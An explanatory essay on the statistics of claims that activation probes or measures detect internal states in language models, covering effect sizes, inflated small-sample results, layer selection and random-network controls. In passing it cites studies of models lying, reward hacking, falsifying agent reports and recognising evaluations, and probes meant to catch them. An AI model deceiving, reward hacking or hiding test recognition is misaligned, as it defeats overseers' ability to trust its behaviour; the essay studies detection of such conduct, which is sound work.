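# Judging claims that a single measure detects an internal state in neural networks: effect sizes, replication and generalisation across models

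## What is claimed when a number is said to detect an internal state

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, produces its text through many intermediate calculations. Researchers with access to a model can record those calculations, and they often try to reduce the record to one number that reveals something the text may leave out, such as whether the model is lying or has recognised a test. They hope to detect an internal state, which is a property that holds inside the model whatever text it produces. Taking a statement to be false is one example.

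Companies as well as academics make claims of this type. The interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) "a clear internal signal" that accompanies reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating at it), and built detectors from it. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". To judge such a claim, a reader has to know what the number is and how many separate things the claim asserts.

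### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the list. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer while processing an input. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small models with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, so the activation of one token at one layer is a point in 768-dimensional space. Larger models have more layers and more numbers per token.

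A direction is a vector in that space along which, a researcher proposes, two kinds of input differ. The simplest recipe is subtraction. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, had models play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each character, and subtracted the honest group's mean from the deceptive group's. A new response then gets a score according to how far its own average activation lies along the result. With m₁ and m₀ for the two group means and z for the new activation:

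w = m₁ − m₀, and score(z) = (z · w) / ‖w‖

In a two-dimensional example, if the deceptive mean is (4, 3) and the honest mean is (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The deceptive mean scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 on this direction, and the honest mean scores −0.2. A new response at (2, 1) scores 2.0, slightly nearer the honest mean. Subtracting the means gives a direction for any two groups, even two random halves of the same set of prompts, and the researcher chooses what to call it.

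A probe is a simple classifier, or a single direction, that predicts a label from activations. Researchers often fit its weights to labelled examples instead of taking the difference between class means. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that multiplies each token's activation by one weight vector, averages the products over the tokens, and raises a flag when the average passes a threshold. A flat boundary can almost always separate forty points in 768 dimensions perfectly, whatever their labels. A probe's score on its own training examples is therefore close to worthless, and the useful score comes from examples left out of the fitting.

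### AUROC and Cohen's d

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three lies score 5, 3 and 2, and three honest answers score 4, 1 and 0. The lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value far below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score positive cases below negative ones. Al Zami and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.12 for a standard probe on one set of lies, in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

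AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor in use has only one, usually a strict one. In the benchmark *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests whether AI agents deceive under pressure, a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 agent runs with falsification and 295 without. At a threshold where 1% of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe caught seven of the 37 falsifying runs (18.9%). At 5%, it caught all 37. The probe's activations came from a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of a Gemini agent, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the transcripts differ, not what happened inside Gemini.

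Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, the typical spread within the groups. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large, and advised researchers to use these labels only when they had no better basis for judging an effect's size. An effect that is large by this standard can still be too small for reliable detection. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and a monitor with that d, set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, would catch roughly 6% of the real cases.

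Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the spread within the groups, so it depends on both. A researcher who writes twenty near-copies of one prompt for each condition gets little spread within each group and therefore a large d, even if the difference in means is the same as it would be with more varied prompts.

### The participation ratio

Some claims concern the overall shape of a set of activations and involve no particular direction. The participation ratio (PR) measures how many dimensions the set effectively uses. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) gives the computation. One collects the activation vectors, subtracts their mean, and forms the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on of that matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular axes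 fitted to the cloud of points. Then:

PR = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

If a cloud has eigenvalues 3, 3, 3 and 3, they sum to 12 and their squares sum to 36, so PR = 144/36 = 4 and the cloud uses all four dimensions equally. If the eigenvalues are 9, 1, 1 and 1, they still sum to 12, but their squares sum to 84, so PR = 144/84, or about 1.7. The total variance is the same, but most of it is now on one axis. PR can range from 1 to the width of the layer, though real values are far below that maximum. In the 768-wide models that Oskin trained, PR was about ten in the middle layers and seventy or more in the last layer.

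PR measures how many directions the points spread in and ignores how far they spread, so doubling every activation leaves it unchanged. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a claim that language models all give much the same answers. Of twelve topics for a metaphor, "time" drew the most tightly bunched answers from individual models. Yet it was among the most diverse by PR and a related count, because the small differences between answers lay in many directions.

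PR also depends on the number of samples. N vectors give at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so their PR cannot exceed N − 1 however wide the model is. *Intention Collapse* (2026), which uses PR to study reasoning, checks its trends against two other estimators of dimension to guard against artefacts when dimensions far outnumber samples. PR can also fall for reasons unrelated to thinking, such as failed training. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), healthy training runs averaged about 98 to 107 effective dimensions over the first five layers, while the runs excluded as failures averaged 30 to 46. Two of the failed runs dropped to 2.2 and 1.1 at a single layer.

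### One claim, four steps

An invented example will serve to keep the pieces apart. A laboratory gives one model 20 prompts that ask it to reflect on itself and 20 that ask about other things. For each prompt it computes the PR of the response's token activations at one layer. The mean is 28 for the ordinary prompts and 24 for the reflective ones, with a pooled standard deviation of 5, so d = 0.8. The laboratory announces that the layer's participation ratio falls when a model "reflects on itself". That sentence asserts four things:

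1. The number differs between these two sets of prompts.
2. It differs because of the named state, self-reflection.
3. The model uses that state, so that changing it would change what the model does.
4. Other models have it too.

The laboratory's forty values bear directly on the first assertion only. Twenty prompts are a small sample, and significant results reported from small studies tend to overstate the effect. Statistical theory, fresh prompts and a comparison with arbitrary measures all help address this. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the same responses as their own, and held that a real finding should fall outside the middle 95% of the results. They also marked as post hoc the layers they had chosen after seeing results, because a laboratory that tries forty layers and reports the best one has had forty chances to get a strong result by luck.

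Most of the problems arise with the second assertion, because two sets of prompts rarely differ in only one respect. Reflective prompts contain "you" and "your" more often. They may also draw shorter answers, and having fewer tokens is enough to lower the maximum possible PR. Researchers can address this with matched prompts, which differ only in the feature under study, and with null controls, which run the same analysis where the state cannot be present. Tests on networks whose inner workings are already known also help. In the set of lies about hazardous knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues found that checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, without using activations. They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", which for Llama left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. On those, none of their directions built from role-play scored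 outside the random band at Llama's middle layer.

A result can depend heavily on the comparison chosen. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined a claim based on comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are hardly similar. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% of the pairs passed the original threshold for convergence. As often happens with a better control, the effect shrank but did not disappear, and the original same-prompt pairs still passed two to three times as often.

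To test the third assertion, a researcher has to alter the activations and observe the effect. The intervention needs a control, because almost any large disturbance harms a model. Oskin rotated the vectors that a model mixes between tokens towards the directions from which it picks its next word. A 10-degree turn did 64 times as much damage as a random turn of the same size. With the mixing switched off, the ratio fell to 1.05, which showed that the extra damage came through the mixing. Such a test would be difficult for the invented laboratory, because PR summarises many activations and there is no single vector to add or remove. The laboratory also cannot assume that a lower PR affects the model's abilities. When Oskin trained models under a constraint that cut their effective dimensions in the working layers from about 25 to 14, three standard measures of language ability stayed within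 the normal range.

Only repeating the experiment on other models can test the fourth claim. On three of four models, the main role-play direction of Al Zami and colleagues generalised to new kinds of lie better than probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed on Qwen. Researchers rebuild the direction for each model in such repeats because the vector itself does not transfer between models. Oskin found that two models differing only in their random starting point represented concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated frames.

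Passing a later step does not make up for failing an earlier one. If shorter answers cause the fall in PR, the fall may well appear in ten models out of ten and still have nothing to do with self-reflection. Similarly, pushing a model along a direction can change its behaviour even if the direction is mislabelled.

### Why the answer matters

Developers oversee AI systems mainly by having other models check their actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this is getting harder because several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Internal measures are an obvious fallback. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts and judged such methods a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.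 Linear probes are the exception, since developers have begun to deploy them. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They add little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway, but Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

A monitor's job determines how many of the four steps it needs. A misuse probe that responds to the vocabulary of hacking may be useful for as long as attackers use that vocabulary. A developer who cites the absence of internal signs of test recognition as evidence that a model behaves well relies fully on the second step.

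Assessments of AI welfare also rely on measures of internal states. Models' self-reports are weak evidence. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a change of framing alone shifted them by a d of 0.85 in GPT-5.1 and 3.34 in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore used emotion probes alongside self-reports when it assessed the welfare of Claude Mythos Preview. In related work, Anthropic derived activation vectors for 171 emotion words from stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It described these as "functional emotions", which influence behaviour whether or not they correspond to any feeling. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a study of how one model handles choices about pain and pleasure, also distinguishes internal representations from feelings. Many theories of welfare treat positive and negative feelings as central, so internal directions that represent them are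 relevant evidence, but a model could acquire these directions from associations in language without experiencing anything.

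## Why small studies report effects that are too large

The invented laboratory compared 20 reflective prompts with 20 ordinary ones and found a d of 0.8. Even if it chose one layer beforehand and reported the only analysis it ran, the true d, which it would find with an unlimited supply of similar prompts, is likely to be smaller than 0.8. Most studies that reach readers have passed a significance test, and a small study can pass only if its estimate is large. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse.

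### How the significance filter works

If the laboratory repeated its study many times with fresh prompts, its estimates of d would scatter around the true value. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of that scatter. For two groups of n prompts each, and a modest d, it is roughly √(2/n):

SE = √(2/20) = √0.1 ≈ 0.32

By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as far from zero less than 5% of the time. With 40 prompts, the estimate has to lie about 2.02 standard errors from zero:

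smallest significant d ≈ 2.02 × 0.316 ≈ 0.64

So this laboratory could never report a significant d of 0.3 or 0.5, even if that were the truth.

If the true d is 0.3, it lies 0.3/0.316 = 0.95 standard errors above zero. To be significant, an estimate must then exceed the true value by at least 2.02 − 0.95 = 1.07 standard errors by luck. About 14% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, and an exact calculation, which allows for uncertainty about the spread within the groups, gives about 15%. This probability is the study's power, the chance of a significant result when an effect of the stated size is real.

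The average significant estimate can be calculated from the standard normal curve, where the mean of the values above a cut-off is the curve's height at the cut-off divided by the area above it. At a cut-off of 1.07, the height is 0.225 and the area is 0.142, which gives a mean of 1.58. The true effect is 0.95 standard errors above zero, so the average significant estimate is 0.95 + 1.58 = 2.53 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.316, that is an effect of 2.53 × 0.316 = 0.80.

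The laboratory's result is thus just what an average significant study would report if the true d were 0.3. For a detector, that is the difference between an AUROC of 0.71 and one of 0.58. Dividing 0.80 by 0.3 gives an exaggeration ratio of about 2.7. Larger samples bring it down, as the same calculation shows for a true d of 0.3:

| Prompts per group | Power | Average significant d | Exaggeration ratio |
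|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 32% | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 56% | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 175 | 80% | 0.34 | 1.1 |

The exaggeration ratio depends only on how many standard errors the true effect is from zero, so the same figures hold for studies of patients or survey respondents. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a study of clinical trials, puts the ratio at about 2.9 when power is 13%. In *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, Ioannidis (2008) simulated studies of an exposure that multiplies the odds of a disease by 1.25. The median statistically significant study reported 1.29 with 1,000 people per group and 2.73 with 50 per group. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds that when researchers compare the accuracy of two language classifiers, the exaggeration also grows as the test set shrinks and as the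 classifiers get closer in accuracy.

Whether a study is small depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) discusses a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had a girl first 56% of the time, compared with 48% for the others, a statistically significant difference. But known influences on the sex ratio, such as parental age or birth order, mostly shift it by less than two percentage points, and Gelman and Carlin expected any true effect of attractiveness to be well under one. Even if the effect were a full point, significant results from a survey of that size would overstate its size by a factor of eight on average, and 19% of them would point in the wrong direction.

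The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study. A researcher who uses the study's own inflated estimate will conclude that power was fine. With a true d of 0.8, the invented laboratory would have had a power of about 69% and an exaggeration ratio of only 1.2. Demographers can draw on a large literature on sex ratios, but nothing similar exists for the participation ratio of a self-reflecting model, so the 0.3 used here is an assumption. The method's usefulness is also disputed. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use these tools, because he does not want to summarise evidence by its significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, given how firmly the original article recommended them. It seems unwise to divide a published d by 2.7 and call the result a correction. The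 bias itself is not in doubt, since *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) contains a proof that the relative exaggeration falls steadily as power rises.

Selecting significant results does little to inflate estimates of very large effects. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a d of about 2.9. With a true effect that large, almost every study with 20 prompts per group would reach significance, so the selection would exclude very few results. Many published probe scores are in this range, so low power is not the main reason to doubt them.

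### Picking the best layer

Laboratories rarely know beforehand which layer will show an effect, so they look at all of them. Suppose a model has 30 layers, the two kinds of prompt truly differ at none of them, and the noise in each layer is independent. The largest of 30 random draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.04. With a standard error of 0.316, the largest d in the predicted direction will therefore average 2.04 × 0.316 ≈ 0.65 from noise alone, which is just enough for significance. The chance that at least one layer is significant in either direction is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

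Real layers are far from independent. Each layer only updates the output of the one before, so neighbouring layers share most of their content, including chance effects of the laboratory's choice of prompts. If the noise in any two layers has correlation ρ, the shared part moves all the layers up or down together and cannot make one stand out. Picking the best layer therefore exploits only the unshared part, and the expected best d falls to 0.65 × √(1 − ρ), which is 0.46 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.29 for 0.8. However, the same correlation makes a false result look more solid. An unlucky set of prompts that produces a spurious difference at layer 12 will probably produce one at layers 11 and 13 as well, so a smooth run of ten significant layers is much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations.

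Researchers also choose which tokens to include, which responses to exclude and which dimension estimator to use. Ioannidis analysed one simulated dataset of 250 participants in several defensible ways, varying the adjustments and eligibility rules and reclassifying five ambiguous observations. The resulting odds ratios ranged from 1.48 to 2.88.

Searching the layers of a network for a large difference is legitimate, but presenting that difference, from the same data, as a measurement of the chosen layer is an error known as circular analysis. Brain imaging researchers argued publicly about this error. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that many papers reported correlations above 0.8 between a personality trait and activity in some part of the brain. Neither measurement is very reliable.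 With typical reliabilities of 0.8 for the trait and 0.7 for the scan, even a perfect underlying relationship should yield a correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.74.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had computed their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated a trait with activity in every voxel (a small cube of the scanned brain), kept the voxels that correlated strongly, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same scans. Vul and colleagues ran this procedure on pure noise, with 10 simulated subjects and 10,000 voxels, and obtained very high correlations and convincing scatter plots. They also searched 3,315 New York stocks for those that had correlated with the temperature on an Alaskan island over ten trading days. The selected stocks had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

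Circular selection can also make two groups look more different than they are. In one of the papers, activity in a brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked the spot for its correlation in men, so the search could inflate only the men's figure. The invented laboratory would make the same mistake if it chose the layer where PR fell most on reflective prompts, then measured PR there on new control prompts and took the absence of a fall as proof that the effect was specific to reflective prompts.

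*Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), a commentary on this work, accepts that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributes this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. For example, the invented laboratory might divide its 5% threshold by 30 to guard against false alarms across 30 layers. A layer would then need a d of about 1.07 to pass, so if the true d were 0.3, the estimate for every layer that passed would be at least three and a half times too large. The correction prevents false discoveries but makes the surviving estimates less accurate. Fresh data would remove the bias from choosing a layer, but if the laboratory published the fresh result only when it was significant, the published estimates would again tend to be too large.

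### What counts as one observation

The standard error of 0.32 is right only if the 20 prompts in each group are independent draws from the range of prompts that the claim covers. If each group had contained 20 rewordings of a single prompt, it would have been close to a sample of one. The spread might then have been 1 instead of 5, and the laboratory's d would have been 4. A significance test would not have revealed the problem, because it would have compared the difference between the groups only with the scatter among rewordings.

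Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one thing as separate observations, and tokens make it easy to do on a large scale. Suppose a laboratory scores every token along a direction. Twenty responses of 200 tokens yield 4,000 scores per group, but the tokens of one response share a topic, a style and much of the preceding text. If two tokens from the same response have a correlation of 0.2, then the 4,000 scores carry only as much information about the group's mean as

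4,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.2) ≈ 98

independent scores would. A laboratory that enters 4,000 into the formula gets a standard error about 6.4 times too small. At that rate, roughly three out of four comparisons with no true difference would come out significant. Longer responses hardly help, since at this correlation 20 responses can never be worth more than 100 independent tokens. The simplest cure is to average the scores within each response and analyse the 20 averages.

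If a claim is about models in general, the models tested are also a sample. Suppose the true d varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.3. A study of one model with 1,000 prompts per group estimates that model's d with a standard error of about 0.045. The standard error for the average across models is √(0.3² + 0.045²), or about 0.30, and more prompts would barely reduce it. Testing ten models with 20 prompts per group each would lower it to √((0.3² + 0.316²)/10), or about 0.14, with a fifth as many prompts in total. The ten models would have to be trained separately, because ten fine-tuned versions of one base model share most of their training. Variation between models doesn't affect a claim about a single model, such as Anthropic's statement about Claude Sonnet 5.

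### How far one result should move belief

A significant result can come from a real difference or from chance, and its value as evidence depends on how often each produces significant results. Ioannidis argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) that the probability that a claim is true depends on the study's power, on bias, and on how many of the relationships a field examines are real.

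Suppose laboratories propose 1,000 measures like the invented one, and 10% of them truly differ between their two conditions. With 15% power, 15 of the 100 real differences reach significance. So do 45 (5%) of the 900 measures with no real difference. Of the 60 significant results, 15 are real, so a significant result should raise our belief that a measure's difference is real from 10% to 25%.

If an independent group repeats all 60 studies with 80% power, it will on average confirm 12 of the 15 real differences and, by chance, 2.25 of the 45 others. A difference that is significant in both rounds therefore has a probability of 12/14.25, or about 84%, of being real. Each significant result multiplies the odds that a difference is real by the study's power divided by the significance threshold of 0.05, so the small study multiplied them by 3 and the large one by 16.

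Searching over layers without correcting for multiple tests removes most of a significant result's value as evidence. Suppose that a real difference exists at only one of 30 independent layers, where the study has 15% power. The chance that at least one layer is significant is about 81%, compared with 79% if no layer has a real difference. A report that some layer was significant should then raise the probability of a real difference from 10% to only 10.3%.

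The same calculation applies to failed replications. After the first result has raised the probability that the effect is real to 25%, a failure at 80% power should lower it to about 7%, but a failure at 15% power should lower it only to 23%. A critic who reruns a small study with another 20 prompts and finds nothing has therefore shown very little. Replicators can also end up with low power because they trust the published effect size. If the published d is 0.8, the standard calculation recommends 26 prompts per group for 80% power, but if the true d is 0.3, the actual power would be about 18%.

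The 10% starting point is a guess, and dividing effects into real and absent is somewhat artificial. Two sets of prompts with different wording will almost always differ a little on any measure of activations, so the useful question is usually whether the difference is large enough to matter. The 84% also applies only to the first of the laboratory's four assertions, that a difference exists, and not to whether self-reflection causes it.

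### The record in psychology and neuroscience

Psychology has the best-known evidence that published effects shrink when studies are repeated. The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 studies from three journals, using the original materials where it could and registering its plans in advance. The original studies had reported 97 positive results. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the repeats should have been significant, but only 35 were. The mean effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. For two groups of equal size, that is roughly a fall in Cohen's d from 0.88 to 0.40. Results from cognitive psychology replicated about twice as often as those from social psychology.

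Some of the 62 effects that failed to replicate may still be real. The replicators had calculated their power from the original estimates, and if those were inflated, some repeats were too small to detect a weaker effect. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested 274 claims from 54 journals and obtained a significant result in the original direction for 151 of them (55.1%). The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen reasonable definitions of success. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed these data and concluded that one original study and one repeat often provide too little information to judge whether an effect replicated. Estimates that combined the two and corrected for bias in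 the original were much closer to the repeat's result than to the original's.

Neuroscience resembles the work on activations more closely, since it also involves many measurements on few subjects. Across 730 neuroscience studies in meta-analyses from 2011, the median power was 21%, though power varied widely between subfields and was good in some. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2017) extracted 26,841 statistical results from 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. The median d was 0.93 among significant results and 0.24 among the rest. Some of that gap arises because larger true effects reach significance more often, but selecting significant results from small samples would produce the same pattern.

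More direct evidence comes from drawing small samples from a large dataset and comparing their effects with those in the full data, which should be close to the true values. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* does this with electrical recordings of the brain. With 30 participants, power averaged about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant features had effects more than five times as large as in the full data. Effects were measured as a proportion of variance, which grows roughly with the square of d, so a fivefold excess corresponds to a d a little over twice as large as it should be, close to what the theory predicts.

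The case most similar to a probe comes from medicine. Ioannidis describes a signature based on the activity of 70 genes that predicted the course of breast cancer almost perfectly in its first study, and again in an independent group of 19 patients. In a later group of 307 women, it still identified 90% of the bad outcomes but correctly identified only 40% of the women who did well, with an AUC of 0.648. The signature did help predict outcomes, but far less than the early results had suggested, and the first independent replication was too small to show this.

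These rates can't be assumed to hold for research on neural networks. Recording an activation involves almost no measurement error, and a laboratory can run another thousand prompts overnight, far faster than a brain-imaging group could scan another thousand people. But researchers can search through more possible measures in a network, across layers, positions and summary statistics, than in most psychology experiments, and searching takes almost no effort.

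### Remedies and what they cost

A laboratory can avoid circular analysis by choosing the layer on one half of its prompts and measuring d on the other half. Vul and colleagues recommended the same split for brain scans. Splitting makes the estimate less precise. With 10 prompts per group left for scoring, the standard error rises to 0.45 and the smallest significant d to about 0.94, so the laboratory needs to collect more data. It can swap the halves and average the two scores, but it may end up choosing a different layer on each half, and the average then describes the selection procedure rather than any one layer. It can also fix the layer in advance, perhaps from earlier work on the same model. This leaves all the prompts for scoring, but the laboratory may miss an effect in another layer.

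Shuffling the labels is an easy way to test a result after the search has been done. The laboratory randomly assigns the labels "reflective" and "ordinary" to its 40 prompts, searches every layer again, records the best d, and repeats this a thousand times. If the real best d exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the search alone is an unlikely explanation. Because the activations don't change, the test accounts for correlations between layers without anyone having to estimate them. It tests whether a difference exists, but it doesn't correct the inflation in the best layer's d. A separate comparison with untrained networks tests whether the measure reflects anything the model has learned.

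Confidence intervals are easy to report, and they show far more clearly than a single figure how little 40 prompts can establish. The laboratory's d of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 1.44, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.85. But selecting for significance distorts intervals as well as estimates. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* shows that when power is below 50%, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. With a true d of 0.3 and 20 prompts per group, only about 84% of them would.

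Larger samples reduce the exaggeration by making estimates more precise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. Those prompts must also be varied, which makes them harder to produce, since asking a model for 175 paraphrases adds much less information than writing 175 different prompts for each condition. Large samples also make trivial differences statistically significant. With 10,000 prompts per group, a d of 0.03 would be significant even though its AUROC is only 0.51, so results from large samples have to be judged by effect size rather than significance.

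Shrinkage moves an estimate towards zero, by more when the estimate is noisier. If a researcher expects true effects of this kind to centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the laboratory's estimate gets a weight of 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.316²), or 0.47, which reduces it from 0.8 to 0.38. With 175 prompts per group, the weight would be 0.89. Clinical researchers can base the expected spread on thousands of past trials. Researchers studying activation measures have to choose it themselves, and choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 would have reduced the estimate only to 0.63. Shrinkage also understates the rare effect that is large. Laboratories could supply much of the missing information by publishing d for every layer and measure they tried, as geneticists do when they test hundreds of thousands of variants and report all the results in one paper.

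## Tests on networks where the answer is known in advance

Large samples and fresh data guard against chance findings, but they do not show whether a measure responds to the state it is named after. One way to test this is to run the whole analysis on a network already known to have or lack that state. A positive result is a false alarm if the network certainly lacks the state, and a negative result is a miss if someone has deliberately put the state there.

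### A dead salmon and a random network

The best-known false positive of this kind comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photographs and rest, at a threshold of p < 0.001. Sixteen voxels met the threshold, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

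About eight voxels should pass by chance alone (8,064 × 0.001). Neighbouring voxels share noise, as neighbouring layers do, so false alarms tend to cluster. Once Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. In a longer version of the study, they checked 260 brain-imaging papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 193 (74%) had made this correction and 67 had not.

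Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did something similar with BERT, a small language model that researchers often use to classify text. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. At each layer they averaged the activations over the tokens. Several principal components (the axes along which the activations vary most) correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not been fitted to.

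The salmon's voxels held only noise, so correcting for multiple tests removed all the false positives. Some of BERT's significant components may be false positives too, since about one in twenty unrelated components will pass a 5% threshold. The probe's success has a different explanation, which is that a random network contains information about sentiment because its input does.

A rough calculation shows how much information about words an untrained network can preserve. Its random weights assign each word a random vector, which is the same every time the word appears. In BERT's 768 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√768, or 0.036, in size. Suppose we add up the vectors of 25 different words and take the dot product of the sum with the vector for "awful". The result is about 1 if "awful" is among the words and about 0 if it isn't, with noise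 from the other words of about √25 × 0.036 = 0.18. So a single direction in a network that has learned nothing detects the word with a d of about 5.5. A probe can combine the directions for a few dozen such words to tell good reviews from bad ones. Later random layers degrade this information but don't erase it.

### Comparing a trained network with randomised ones

A score of 0.5, or whatever guessing would achieve, is therefore the wrong baseline. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with randomised versions of itself:

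1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out texts, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Build a number B of null networks, which keep the architecture but lose what the network learned, for example by drawing all the weights at random.
3. Run the complete method on each null network, including the fitting of a new probe, and record its score.
4. Count the null networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and compute p = (1 + count)/(B + 1).

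An easy mistake in the third step is to reuse the probe fitted to the trained network. That probe would perform at chance on a random network, so almost any result would look impressive by comparison. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the formula keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level even if B, the number of null networks, is small. If none of 20 null networks matches the trained one, p = 1/21, or 0.048.

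In an appendix to the first version of their paper, Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 20 randomised networks for each. The sentiment probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on randomised networks at any layer. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), the effects were much smaller against randomised networks than against a simple baseline, and they remained significant only in the middle layers.

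The last probe used the activations of Pythia-160M, a small model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Méloux and colleagues randomised the model's layers but kept its learned embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone put the probe about 100 standard deviations above guessing. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above its randomised versions, so its layers had learned something about geography that the embeddings lacked.

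The sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 null networks, the trained network has to beat all of them to reach significance, because if even one does as well, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. A researcher who tested BERT's 12 layers and divided the 5% threshold among them would need at least 239 null networks for any layer to be able to pass. The trained network's advantage also grew towards the later layers, which would be hard to explain if it had learned nothing about sentiment.

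### What to randomise

Checking interpretability methods against random weights became prominent through work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map meant to explain what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. They randomised all the weights, either at once or cumulatively by layer, and separately tested randomising one layer at a time. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data.

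*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends guided backpropagation. It reports that the outcome of the test depends on the images, so a badly chosen null control can make a working method fail. If a picture shows one object on a plain background, a random network's map may well outline that object too, because it has the only edges. The experimenters therefore made images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked clearly different from a random network's.

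Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. For their control task, they kept the network unchanged but randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which tag, whereas shuffling labels across examples would leave it nothing to learn. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

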